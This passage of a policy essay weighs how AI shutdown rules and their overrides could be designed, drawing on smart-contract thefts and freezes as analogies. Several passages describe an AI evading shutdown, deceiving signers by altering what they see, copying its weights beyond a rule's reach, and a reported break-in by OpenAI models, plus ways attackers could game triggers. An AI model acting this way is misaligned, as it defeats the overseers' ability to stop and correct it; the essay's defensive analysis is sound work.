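In the example, $H$ must be at least 101 times $D$. If a wrongful stop costs 1 million dollars, stopping on every alarm makes sense only when stopping on a true alarm averts at least 101 million dollars of harm.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last 1 percent of dangers. With the detection rate still at 99 percent, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is true | $H$ must exceed |
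|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 101 times $D$ |
| 0.01% | 9% | 10 times $D$ |
| 0.001% | 50% | about the same as $D$ |

Perfect detection would lower the required ratio only from 101 to 100 if the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1 percent. It would catch one more dangerous case in every hundred, which could matter enormously, but each alarm would be only slightly more likely to be real.

This is the best argument for OpenAI's half hour of human review. If staff can dismiss nine out of ten false alarms and no true ones, the chance that a shutdown is justified rises from 1 percent to 9 percent.

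### When somebody gains from a false alarm

The calculation assumes that false alarms happen at a steady rate. That may be true of accidents, but it isn't true once somebody can profit from a shutdown, because they can create harmless activity that looks dangerous. In that case, $q$ depends on how many false alarms they can afford to cause.

The best monitor in the table produces 99 true alarms and 100 false ones in 10 million checks. If an attacker stages another 800 false alarms, the chance that an alarm is true falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. Stopping is then worthwhile only if $H$ is at least about nine times $D$, even though neither the monitor nor the AI system has changed. Developers could therefore test the monitor thoroughly on ordinary data and still get $q$ badly wrong.

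An attacker can also choose when to trigger the shutdown, and would naturally pick the time when $D$ is highest. Black Thursday shows how much the harm from a shutdown can depend on what else is happening. A company might stop a competitor's system just before a product launch. Someone betting against a developer's shares could profit much like the attacker in the MakerDAO analysis, but without having to destroy anything of their own.

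A rule's designers would therefore do better to ask whether an attacker would have to spend more money or time causing a false trip than anybody could gain from it. MakerDAO could at least estimate both amounts, since it knew the price of its token and roughly how much of it people could borrow. For an AI system, the gain might include market share, ransom or a military advantage, and the attack might take no more than a few hours of suspicious-looking prompts. Charging people to raise an alarm isn't a good solution, because it would also deter honest reports.

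If false alarms become common, staff may ignore them or persuade managers to raise the threshold. An attacker who wants a dangerous run to continue could cause false alarms to get this result.

### Fail-closed licences

A shutdown rule also needs a default for when a signal or permission doesn't arrive. A broken connection can cause a false shutdown if the default is to shut down (fail closed), or a missed one if the default is to keep running (fail open). The Parity wallets happened to fail closed. After the library was gone, devops199 found that a wallet would confirm any address as an owner and worried that someone might exploit this. But requests to move money did nothing, so neither thieves nor the owners could take it.

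Buterin's soft pause is fail-closed, so any one of its three signing bodies can halt all the equipped machines by withholding its signature. Anyone who can prevent one body from signing, for instance through a cyberattack or a court order, can halt them too. An attacker would not need to forge signatures or steal keys to do this, as they would to keep the machines running against the bodies' wishes.

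Accidents alone could be a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each body has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week for reasons unrelated to danger, and that these failures are independent. The rule could require three signatures, two or only one:

| Signatures needed | Chance of an accidental halt in a year | Bodies that must refuse to cause a deliberate halt |
|---|---|---|
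| All three | 14% | One |
| Any two | 0.016% | Two |
| Any one | Practically zero | All three |

Requiring two signatures almost eliminates accidental halts, but a body that correctly sees a danger then has to convince another before it can stop anything. Buterin chose the first row, which makes sense if failing to halt when necessary is much worse than halting by mistake. Because his signatures are all-or-nothing, no one can withhold one to shut down a single competitor.

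A longer permission gives people more time to fix an accident. If the bodies sign several days before the old permission expires, a network failure of a few hours won't cause a shutdown. But the extra time also lets a dangerous system run for several more days after a body decides to stop signing. Stockpiles of offline licences have the same advantage and drawback.

The flexHEG design includes a short list of computing that is always permitted. The list reduces the harm from a deadlock over updates, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose model was too large to qualify.

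### Chips that disable themselves

A missing signature causes a temporary halt, but a flexHEG chip that blows its own fuses is permanently disabled. The design guards well against an attack like the Parity freeze, where anyone on the internet could call the kill function, because its tamper detection can't be reached remotely. An attacker would need physical access to each enclosure, which makes it hard to destroy thousands of chips at once.

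A low measured rate of false alarms doesn't rule out a flaw that all the detectors share. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, a false alarm destroys the chip, and one detector in 10,000 gives a false alarm each year. The company loses about ten chips a year, or $300,000, which it can easily afford. But if every detector registers the same unusual vibration or temperature as a break-in, an earthquake or a cooling failure could destroy all $3 billion worth of chips. The measured rate wouldn't reveal this risk, because it comes from chips failing separately under ordinary conditions.

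Designers could use several kinds of detector, so that one mistake doesn't affect every chip. They could also choose the milder response, which erases only the chip's secret keys. A manufacturer might then be able to inspect the chip and install new keys. But the milder response gives weaker protection against an owner who wants to escape the rule.

### If the missed trip is the one nobody can undo

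People who favour fail-closed rules can accept this arithmetic and still reach the opposite conclusion. A company can restart a model that it stopped by mistake, but nobody can undo the release of a deadly virus or the escape of an AI system that people can no longer control. If a disaster would cost a trillion dollars and only one alarm in a hundred is true, stopping is still justified whenever a wrongful shutdown costs less than about $10 billion. On this view, Parity and Black Thursday are poor guides to AI because they cost people money, while the worst AI disasters could kill millions of people.

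This is a strong argument for accepting many false trips, as long as they really are reversible. It doesn't justify blowing fuses on weak evidence, and it doesn't cover deaths in a hospital whose system stops in the middle of an emergency. If $H$ is large enough, the argument also has the awkward consequence that the system shouldn't run at all, however good the trigger is. The monitor in the first example misses 1 percent of dangers, so when it is silent there is still about a one in 10 million chance that the danger is present. Someone who believes that $H$ is more than 10 million times $D$ should therefore want the system off whatever the monitor reports.

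Between those extremes, designers can do more by making the stop less harmful than by arguing over whether false or missed trips are worse. An alarm could first cut an AI system's connection to outside networks, leaving its computation and memory intact while somebody investigates. If disconnecting the system does a twentieth as much harm as a full shutdown, in the first example it is worthwhile when it averts at least about five times the harm of a full shutdown, instead of 101 times. But disconnection is useless against a system that has already copied itself elsewhere.

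## Is the rule safer with or without someone who can change it?

A rule that sometimes misfires needs somebody who can correct it, and that person can also weaken it or switch it off. Thieves have used this power to empty smart contracts. Other losses grew because nobody could change the contract, or because the people who could had to wait. The DAO's contract gave nobody an override, yet people recovered the stolen money within five weeks of the theft in June 2016.

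### How people got The DAO's money back

The fund's slow exit procedure also delayed the thief. Junion (2021) explains in *The DAO hack* that after the 27-day wait, moving the stolen ether out of the child fund required a new proposal and another two weeks. Everyone else therefore had about 41 days to respond.

The thief had stopped after taking about 30 percent of the fund, for reasons nobody has explained, but anyone could use the same flaw to take the rest. A few Ethereum developers, who called themselves the Robin Hood group, decided to drain it themselves. Their first attempt failed when one member, Alex Van de Sande, lost his internet connection half an hour before a deadline, and the next day the others were busy. Four days after the theft, new attackers began to drain the fund, and the group acted. Large investors gave them tokens, which let them withdraw faster than the attackers,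 and they secured 7.2 million ether.

This only moved the ether into another child fund that ran the same faulty code. According to Hacking Distributed (2016), the thief had also followed other investors into their own splits, which made it possible to attack those too. People had to act from outside the contract to end the fight.

On the day of the theft, Buterin had proposed a soft fork, which makes a blockchain's rules stricter. Miners, who assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. The money would stay frozen while people discussed what to do with it.

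On 28 June, two days before the soft fork was due to take effect, Hacking Distributed described a serious flaw in it. One contract can call another, so miners often can't tell whether a transaction will touch the frozen funds until they have run it. Normally the sender pays for that work even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, miners would have had to discard the transaction and collect nothing. Anyone could have kept them busy with worthless computation at almost no cost, leaving most blocks empty. The same day, Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, rated the problem's likelihood and severity as high. Bitcoin Magazine recounts that the developers abandoned the plan because of this risk.

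Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist who had helped write the earlier call for a moratorium on the fund, thought the flaw was a blessing in disguise. In IBTimes' *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*, he reasoned that it would also prevent a few large miners from changing Ethereum on their own. But the episode should worry anyone who plans to repair a shutdown rule in an emergency. The software meant to freeze one thief's money had been out for only four days, and it would have let a stranger jam the whole network.

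The remaining option was a hard fork. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) announced in *To fork or not to fork* that a vote weighted by ether holdings would decide whether Ethereum's main software adopted the fork by default. The fork received 87 percent of the weighted vote. On 20 July, the new rules moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and rescuers' funds into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. Everyone else's transactions since the theft still stood. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain. The chain without the fork became Ethereum Classic.

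### What "unstoppable" meant in practice

The network's operators changed the balances that The DAO's code controlled but never edited the code itself. For the investors, this had the same effect as editing it. A contract on a public blockchain can therefore be stopped if most operators choose to intervene.

This kind of override has no designated holder and no written limits. Wilcke insisted that no single entity could make the decision, not even the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network's development. Even so, the vote set the default in software that the foundation's own developers maintained. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the foundation's resources to the new chain. Critics also complained of conflicts of interest. *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) reports that some influential supporters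 of the fork had put money into The DAO and stood to get it back. A formal procedure could at least have required them to declare this or abstain.

Access to the override was also unequal. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, recalls that the thief controlled 5 percent of all ether and that another 10 percent was still at risk. The owners of the frozen Parity wallets, who held less than 1 percent between them, never got a fork. Access to an override of an immutable AI shutdown rule might be similarly unequal. If the rule halted most of the world's AI chips by mistake, governments and manufacturers would probably find a way around it, but a small company caught by the same error would be much less likely to do so.

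The rescue took 33 days, and it worked because the thief had to wait too. The first bZx thefts each took a single transaction.

### When the power to change let thieves in

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to be worth a dollar, had an emergency procedure for quick repairs. A proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this procedure to take everything:

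1. They submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to themselves, described as a donation to Ukraine.
2. They waited 24 hours.
3. They took a flash loan of about 1 billion dollars and used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes.
4. They approved the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loan, all in one transaction.

Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024, *SoK*) put the damage to Beanstalk at about 182 million dollars and the attacker's profit at about 76 million. Beanstalk could then do little except ask for the money back. It offered a bounty of 1.8 million dollars for the return of 90 percent (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

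Beanstalk did have a 24-hour delay, but it came before the vote. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that newly acquired tokens carried votes immediately, so the attacker could wait first and borrow afterwards. If the delay had come between the vote and the transfer, a flash loan would have been useless, and the attacker would have needed a billion dollars of their own or a longer loan.

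Votes are vulnerable even without flash loans. Of the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, 14 involved somebody getting or already holding enough tokens to sway a decision. In their sample of 26 DAOs, holders used an average of only 5 percent of all tokens in recent votes, and in three DAOs a single delegate controlled a majority of the delegated votes. Most token holders evidently don't think voting is worth the trouble, so someone who wants control needs fewer tokens to get it.

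Attentive voters can also approve a harmful proposal. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash's token holders that closely resembled one they had already accepted. After they approved it, the attacker destroyed the proposal's code, replaced it with different code and withdrew tokens held by the governance system. The payment pools did not have this weakness because nobody, including the token holders, could change them.

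The largest theft of this kind was at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 21 February 2025. Bybit kept ether in a multisig wallet, so one stolen key would not have been enough. Thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the wallet's supplier, and altered the web page that Bybit's signers used. The page showed a routine transfer, but the signers were giving valid signatures to a transaction that replaced the code behind the wallet's proxy. The new code let the thieves take about 1.5 billion dollars.

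This doesn't require an attacker. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a bug in Tally, a popular voting website, that recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favour. The bug went unnoticed for almost four months in 2021. Voters had no easy way to check that what they were signing matched what they had chosen on the screen.

In April 2026, thieves took about 285 million dollars from Drift, a trading platform on Solana. Any two of the five signers on its security council could use the council's powers, and their decisions took effect without a delay. The thieves tricked members into signing transactions in advance. Signed Solana transactions normally expire within minutes, but these used a feature that keeps them valid until someone submits them, so the thieves could choose when to use them. They took over the administrator's powers, made the platform accept a nearly worthless token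 as collateral, and withdrew real assets against it. Drift is a more useful example than Bybit for someone designing an override, because a delay would have given the other members time to object, and a short expiry would have made the old signatures invalid.

Requiring more signatures would help less than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people hold keys. A thief has a 5 percent chance of corrupting or deceiving each of them separately, and each has a 10 percent chance of being out of reach in an emergency:

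| Signatures needed | Thief gets enough | Too few signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.003% | 8% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 41% |

These figures assume that the thief has to approach the signers one by one. At Bybit, one altered web page deceived all the signers. If there is also a 1 percent chance of such an attack succeeding, the thief's chance of success is at least 1 percent in every row. Requiring four signatures instead of three then lowers the thief's chance only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent, but makes it about nine times as likely that honest signers can't act. Having the signers view the transaction in separate software on unrelated devices would do more good than requiring a fourth signature.

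### Threatening to destroy the power

In November 2023, an attacker bought enough votes to try to seize the remaining assets of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project. The other token holders narrowly outvoted the attacker. Fearing another attempt, they threatened to lock up the assets permanently by proposing to give control of them to a contract that nobody controlled.

A second attacker then made a proposal and bought more votes than the first. But voting on the lock-up had already started, so the new votes didn't count there. The lock-up would also take effect before the second attacker's proposal, so the attacker risked winning with nothing left to control. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker settled for about 10,000 dollars and withdrew.

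This is Schelling's point about giving up a power, though the holders never had to carry out the threat. Once the danger had passed, they gave control to a multisig account held by former contributors rather than leave nobody in control. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the escape from the two attacks partly to luck, which seems right, since the first attacker bought too few tokens.

### When nobody could act in time

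Compound is the lender whose borrowers lost money to a bad price in 2020. The following year, its token holders unanimously approved a new way of distributing COMP, the voting token it gave users as a reward. The update took effect on 29 September 2021 and contained an error that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

Nobody could stop the mistake right away, even though everyone could see it. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said in a statement quoted by NewsBTC that there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution". Any change had to go through a seven-day process. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound had adopted this process to keep anyone from rushing through malicious code.

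Within hours, a developer proposed switching the rewards off temporarily. The proposal passed, but the developer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software. The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update. Meanwhile, according to Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*, somebody had used another function to move a further $68.8 million worth of COMP into the leaking contract.

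Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that users had returned about 163,000 COMP, 130,000 had never left the contract, and about 200,000 were still missing. At roughly $300 each, the missing tokens were worth about $60 million.

The delay held up Compound's repair, and it hadn't helped earlier, when the faulty update went through the same process and nobody caught the error. A pause key that could stop only the rewards would have limited the damage, and honest users would merely have received their tokens late. But the case also supports making code immutable, because Compound would never have had this bug without the power to update its code.

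Balancer, an exchange on several blockchains, had a pause key that covered only some of its pools. On 3 November 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in pools of one type. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) put the losses at more than 120 million dollars. Their firm, OpenZeppelin, had audited an earlier version of Balancer's code that did not yet contain the flaw. The Paypers reports that Beanstalk's auditors had also finished before its developers introduced the weakness that was exploited. An audit doesn't cover later amendments, so a rule that people can amend needs a new inspection each time they change it.

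Rekt's *Balancer* reports that automated emergency controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, Balancer had frozen every version 6 pool that it could pause. But no one could pause the older version 5 pools anymore, because the period for doing so had expired. They were still handling millions of dollars, and the attacker continued to empty them.

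A pause power that expires keeps administrators from freezing users' money forever. The usual reasoning is that a contract that has run safely for a while no longer needs to be pausable. But Balancer's oldest pools had the same kind of flaw as its newer ones, so years of safe operation were poor evidence that they were safe. The power to pause them expired while the contracts kept running, which is much riskier than the mixed design described earlier, where the shutdown rule itself expires.

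Others could still recover some of the stolen money. Berachain, a blockchain with an exchange based on Balancer's code, stopped its network, and AMBCrypto reports that it recovered 12.8 million dollars through a hard fork. StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, separately reclaimed about 20 million dollars. Whether Balancer's users could recover any money therefore depended on which blockchain and token they had chosen.

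### Sui freezes a thief's money

In May 2025, a thief exploited a calculation error at Cetus, an exchange on the blockchain Sui, and took about 223 million dollars. The thief moved roughly 60 million to Ethereum almost at once. Sui's validators, the operators who assemble its blocks, then agreed to ignore transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze the remaining 162 million or so.

This was close to the soft fork that Ethereum had abandoned in 2016. It worked on Sui because validators could reject a transaction by looking at its sender, before running any code. On Ethereum, anyone could have called the frozen contract from a new address, and miners would have discovered the call only after running the transaction's code.

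The freeze alone didn't return any money to Cetus's users. Validators and the people who had staked coins with them voted on a special rule to move the frozen funds without the thief's signature. It passed with about 91 percent of the stake in favor, and the funds went to a multisig account for repayment.

The outcome was good for the victims, and Sui reached it in days, whereas Ethereum had taken more than a month. But Sui has only a little over a hundred validators, which also makes it easier for them to agree quickly on something harmful. A government could now ask the same group to freeze a dissident's account. Ethereum Classic's founders also objected to the precedent, and the objection is fair. But refusing wouldn't necessarily have made Sui safer, since its validators would still have had the same power.

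### How often defenders get a chance

These cases are famous because of the sums involved, so they may not be typical. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) covers 181 attacks and accidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion.

In 103 of the attacks, or 56 percent, defenders had what Zhou and colleagues call a rescue time frame. The attacker placed a hostile contract on the blockchain and used it in a later transaction. In between, anyone could have read the code and tried to prevent the theft. For attacks on flaws in a protocol's design, this gap lasted about an hour on average.

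The figure overstates what people could have done. A defender would have had to pick out one hostile contract among many harmless ones, work out its target and act, usually within the hour. Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could do this at the time, and they suggest that this may be why attackers hadn't combined both steps in one transaction. Attackers could start doing so if defenders got faster.

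Many victims could have paused their contracts once an attack began. Of 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause. The table shows how many of those 87 had used it at each point:

| Time since the attack began | Victims that had paused |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 |
| 6 hours | 25 |
| 12 hours | 36 |
| 24 hours | 43 |
| 48 hours | 51 |

The other 36 hadn't paused within two days. Some may have had no reason to, if a single transaction had already taken everything. Still, only one of the 87 victims paused within the first hour, so having a pause switch clearly didn't mean being ready to use it. A statistical model in the same paper supports this. Faster pausing and open disclosure were associated with smaller losses, but there was no strong evidence that having an audit or a pause switch beforehand was. Zhou and colleagues warn that their sample is small for this kind of model.

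Balancer reacted in 2025 some 20 minutes after the first alert, much faster than most of these, although the delay would be longer if measured from the start of the attack. Automated monitoring probably explains much of the improvement. Sirer expects AI systems to discover flaws faster than people can fix them, so monitoring may not be enough. If he is right, a power to intervene that can be used only after people meet will become less useful every year.

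Somebody can change a supposedly immutable contract if it sits behind a proxy that allows upgrades. Figures from Ebrahimi and colleagues imply that slightly under 5 percent of all contracts on Ethereum in 2022 were such proxies. Among the attacked contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, 28 percent were behind a proxy of some kind, compared with 14 percent of contracts overall. Together with Zhou and colleagues' finding that nearly half the victims could pause, this suggests that keyholders are much more common where large sums are held. It doesn't show that upgrade keys cause thefts, because professional teams with large deposits are more likely to include a key and more attractive to thieves.

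The 5 percent figure is also too low an estimate of how many contracts depend on somebody's continued good behaviour. A contract with no key can still rely on an oracle or token that others control. The Parity wallets relied on a library that a stranger could delete. To find out whether anybody can change an AI shutdown rule, its designers would similarly have to check the test that supplies its scores, the clock that times its licences and the signatures it accepts.

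### Comparing the overrides

| Override | What it stops | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause key | A theft in progress, if somebody notices | Honest users, if the holder or a thief pauses without cause |
| Timelock | A hostile change that somebody spots in time | Everyone waiting for an urgent repair |
| Multiple signers | One stolen key or one corrupt insider | The software they share; the risk that too few are available |
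| Vote | Control by a small group of administrators | Bought or borrowed votes; voters who don't take part |
| Guardian who can cancel decisions | A hostile proposal that has already passed | Reforms that the guardian dislikes |
| Expiry date on the override | Permanent control by the keyholders | Old contracts still in use after the power has gone |

A timelock protects a system only if someone is watching for bad changes during the delay, and a longer delay doesn't help if nobody is. In 2023, an attacker made more than 20 pointless proposals over two months to the DAO of Synthetify, a project on Solana. Each was open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. After confirming that no one was paying attention, the attacker hid malicious code in another proposal and took the funds.

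A guardian can help with this if watching is the guardian's job. But as Feichtinger and colleagues point out, a guardian who can cancel anything effectively decides what passes. Lido, another DAO, takes a milder approach by adding a second round of voting in which people can only object or withdraw their support. This prevents an attacker from winning with a large block of last-minute votes, without requiring anyone to trust a guardian.

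Another approach is to limit how much each decision can change. A DAO could cap what any one proposal may spend, so that an attacker who captured the DAO couldn't take everything at once. With AI, the people who can adjust a computing threshold might be allowed to change it by at most a tenth per quarter. Someone who bribed or tricked them would gain much less, but correcting a threshold that was badly wrong from the start would take years.

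These limits work better together than alone. The most obvious combination lets people pause a contract immediately but makes them wait before changing it. Compound had the wait but not the pause, and Drift's council could make changes without waiting. But even the combination wouldn't have saved Beanstalk, because the whole theft took place in one transaction and nobody had time to pause the contract.

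### Who would hold this power over an AI shutdown rule?

Pausing a contract usually protects its users, but an AI can keep running while its shutdown rule is paused. Any power to suspend or loosen the rule therefore needs the safeguards in the table above, while the power to stop the AI can stay quick and easy to use. The candidates for holding these powers have different weaknesses.

The developer knows the system best and can react within minutes, so it is a good choice to hold the power to stop its own system. But it also has the most to gain from a weaker rule, which makes it a bad choice to hold the power to loosen the rule. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule gives the company both powers.

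A chip manufacturer whose signature can authorize new firmware, as in Petrie's design, would hold an upgrade key to every chip it had sold, and someone might steal that key. Bybit's thieves took 1.5 billion dollars by compromising one computer and getting a few busy people to approve a transaction. A government that wanted to keep its data centres running during an international pause would have more money than those thieves and at least as strong a motive. The manufacturer also sells to the companies that the rule restrains, and they might press it to weaken the rule.

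A regulator has no shares in the system and answers to courts and elected politicians. But it relies on others for information, and the next government may want something different. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one Secretary would decide, which is quick but means that only one person has to be persuaded, misled or replaced.

Several governments or international bodies would be harder to capture than one, which is why Petrie and Aarne propose requiring a quorum of stakeholders to approve changes to a chip's rules. The signers would have to read those changes on equipment that doesn't all come from the same supplier. They would also need staff who understood the changes, or they would be approving a summary, as the Tornado Cash voters did. Requiring a quorum also creates a real chance of deadlock when the rule needs repair.

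Whatever the designers intended, data-centre owners could override the rule if enough of them replaced or bypassed the chips that enforce it. The effect would resemble a hard fork. A few companies and governments own much of the largest AI hardware, so they might find it easier to agree than Ethereum's miners did. If the design gives no one the power to change the rule, that power could in practice fall to these owners.

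An AI system might also influence whoever has the power to change the rule. A model able to break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did, might be able to alter what a signer sees on a screen. It wouldn't have to defeat the rule's code if it could mislead signers into approving an exception. Signers could protect themselves by checking changes on devices the system can't reach, and by not relying on that system, or a close copy of it, to explain the changes. This gets harder as AI writes more of the reports that officials read.

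Even with trustworthy holders, the rule might need a quick repair. Suppose a quorum approves an update that mistakenly lowers a danger threshold, and thousands of harmless systems stop. Raising the threshold again would count as loosening the rule, so a three-month delay on loosening would keep those systems off for three months. After the error at Compound, a member of its forum suggested letting the community quickly undo a faulty update by restoring the previous version. A shutdown rule could allow this too, because people would have already inspected and used the old version, whereas an emergency amendment would be new, like the 2016 soft fork.

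But developers would also like to undo a deliberate tightening. If a quorum lowered the threshold because of a newly discovered danger, the companies affected would have a strong incentive to call it a mistake. The rule could allow a quick return to the previous version only during the first two weeks after an update, and only if independent signers who had no part in approving the update agree that it contains an error. Those signers would still have to tell an error from an unpopular decision, probably under heavy pressure from everyone whose systems had stopped.

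## How far the comparison with smart contracts holds

Buterin compared smart contracts with AI safety in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, published in July 2016 while the stolen ether was still locked in The DAO's child fund. He argued that both fields have the same problem of regulating something complex and clever with a simple rule that stays fixed once made. He wrote that blockchain designers use agents with an IQ of 5 to control agents with an IQ of 150, while AI safety researchers would be using agents with an IQ of 150 to control agents with an IQ of 6,000.

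But some other differences matter more than intelligence for deciding whether anyone should be able to override a shutdown rule.

### Different attackers

Someone who finds a flaw in a smart contract can often profit from it the same day. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, expect blockchains to be an early indicator of how AI will affect security elsewhere, because quick profits encourage attackers and defenders to use each new AI model as soon as it pays.

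Nobody can withdraw money from a shutdown rule, so most thieves would ignore it. The remaining attackers would be rival developers, hostile states, extortionists and the company whose system the rule covers. There would be fewer of them, but they could wait. A thief has to use a flaw before somebody else does, and the theft exposes it. A government that found a way past a chip's licence check would do better to keep it secret until a crisis. Ten years without a known exploit are therefore much better evidence that a contract holding a billion dollars is secure than that a shutdown rule is, because several governments might already know how to defeat the rule.

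This strengthens the arguments both for and against allowing the rule to be amended. Its flaws may be discovered only when somebody exploits them, but a state can pressure whoever holds the key to amend it in ways an ordinary thief could not.

States also care who controls a shutdown rule. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries worried less about the model's dangers than about an American "kill switch" over AI. If one country can trigger or amend a shutdown rule, others have a reason to build chips without it, which favours a rule that no single country controls.

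An attacker could also make the trigger condition true. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) presents a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that hands an AI agent to an heir when a registry records its owner's death. The paper also considers attacks on this design. Somebody could fake a death or suppress the record of a real one, much like a false trip or a missed trip. The gravest attack is to kill the owner. The paper is speculative, but Eisenberg did something comparable at Mango when he drove up the actual price that the oracle was reading. Similarly, a rival could trick a competitor's AI into doing something dangerous, and stopping it would then be correct. Better monitoring wouldn't prevent this, but making the stop brief and less disruptive would at least reduce what the rival gained.

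Ether doesn't try to get out of a contract, but an AI might try to avoid a shutdown. A rule that nobody can repair is in more danger if the AI is better at finding flaws in code than at deceiving people, whereas the signers are the weak point if it is better at deception. Nobody knows which will be true of the systems that matter most, so this difference doesn't clearly favour either side.

### Fewer chances to learn

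Programmers have learned a lot from one another's losses. After The DAO, they wrote ready-made guards against re-entrancy that any developer can now copy. Buterin predicted that later DAOs would learn a great deal from the first, and many did. Even so, thieves took tens of millions of dollars from the exchange Curve in July 2023 because a faulty compiler had produced re-entrancy guards that didn't work.

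A worldwide shutdown rule might face only one serious test. A simple calculation shows how little one success would prove. If a rule has passed $n$ independent tests without failing, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5 percent of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate that the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
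| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Operators can add tests by holding drills, such as shutting down one data centre every week. Drills work well for checking the signal and the power switch. Operators learn much less from them about an AI that is trying to avoid the shutdown, or about a shutdown that affects every customer at once.

Attacks on smart contracts are also public. Allen and colleagues suggest that researchers could use blockchain records to measure how advances in AI change the number and size of thefts. But a company could easily keep a failed AI shutdown to itself, so others wouldn't learn from it.

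These are all reasons not to make a rule permanent at the start. As a partial substitute for experience, Buterin suggested having several teams build the same piece independently, so that one team's oversight is more likely to be noticed. Two controllers written this way would probably not share a programming error, but they would share any mistake in the condition both teams were told to implement.

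### Contracts that haven't failed

Judging smart contracts by famous thefts makes them look worse than they are, because contracts that work as intended rarely make the news. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several.

Some immutable contracts also have long records with no publicly known theft through a flaw in their own code:

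- Wrapped ether, a contract that swaps ether for an equivalent token, has run since December 2017 and has held millions of ether. Its code is only a few dozen lines long.
- The second version of the exchange Uniswap has run since May 2020 and has at times held billions of dollars. A keyholder can switch on a small fee but can't change the trading code.
- Ethereum's deposit contract, which takes in the coins that operators stake, has run since late 2020 and holds tens of millions of ether. Specialists proved its compiled code correct before launch.

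These three contracts are the best evidence that people can write immutable code that lasts. But they do very little, and none needs an oracle. The deposit contract has no withdrawal function for a thief to exploit. A shutdown rule's power switch could be about as simple, but its trigger couldn't, because it depends on facts about the outside world. The record therefore supports making the small mechanical parts of a rule immutable, but not its definition of danger.

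Choosing contracts because they survived also biases the sample. If each year counts as one test, five safe years for a single contract can't rule out a 45 percent chance of failure per year. Ruling out a chance above 3 percent takes 100 safe contract-years, from contracts chosen before anyone knew which would last. The Anthropic study from December 2025 came closer to a fair sample, and its AI agents found new flaws in only 0.07 percent of contracts with no known flaws. The true share could be much higher, because those agents surely missed some flaws that newer models would find.

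Losses can also be measured against the money at risk. Zhou and colleagues counted 3.24 billion dollars in losses over four years, which is 1.3 percent of the 253 billion they give as the peak amount held in decentralised finance during that time. A yearly rate requires the average amount held. If we assume that was a fifth of the peak, contracts lost about 1.6 percent a year.

Neither percentage is reliable. The losses cover only two blockchains, while the peak amount held covers the whole industry. The amount held also counts some money twice, because people deposit a token in one contract, get a receipt for it and deposit the receipt in another. Above all, the figures mix immutable contracts with upgradeable ones, so they don't show which kind is safer.

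Even a perfectly accurate loss rate for smart contracts would be of limited use for AI. An investor with money in many contracts can absorb a loss of 1.6 percent a year, but a shutdown rule that works 98.4 percent of the time might fail on the one occasion when people need it.

### Machines the rule can't reach

A contract directly controls its assets, because the network moves its ether only when the code allows it, but a shutdown rule has to act on physical machines, including some that its authors may not know about.

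During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models kept running on OpenAI's own computers. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay about the incident, points out that someone could ultimately have shut them down. If the models had copied their weights elsewhere, a shutdown rule that covered only OpenAI's computers would not have stopped the copies.

Developers also publish weights deliberately. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) write that altered versions of a published model appear within days and that its creator can't recall them. They describe volunteers training models together over the internet, and one of those models has 72 billion parameters. Nobody acting alone can halt such a run. Hu and Rong call this the "No-Off Problem", a term from an earlier paper.

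Neither an override nor an immutable rule helps against a copy of the system that nobody can find. An automatic shutdown helps if it happens before the system copies itself. Expiring licences help even if nobody knows that a dangerous copy exists, but only on chips that require them.

Limited reach also weakens the case for tolerating false alarms. If a shutdown reaches the dangerous copy only half the time, law-abiding users still lose their service every time. In the earlier example, where one alarm in a hundred is true, the harm a shutdown must avert then roughly doubles, from 101 to 202 times the harm of a wrongful stop.

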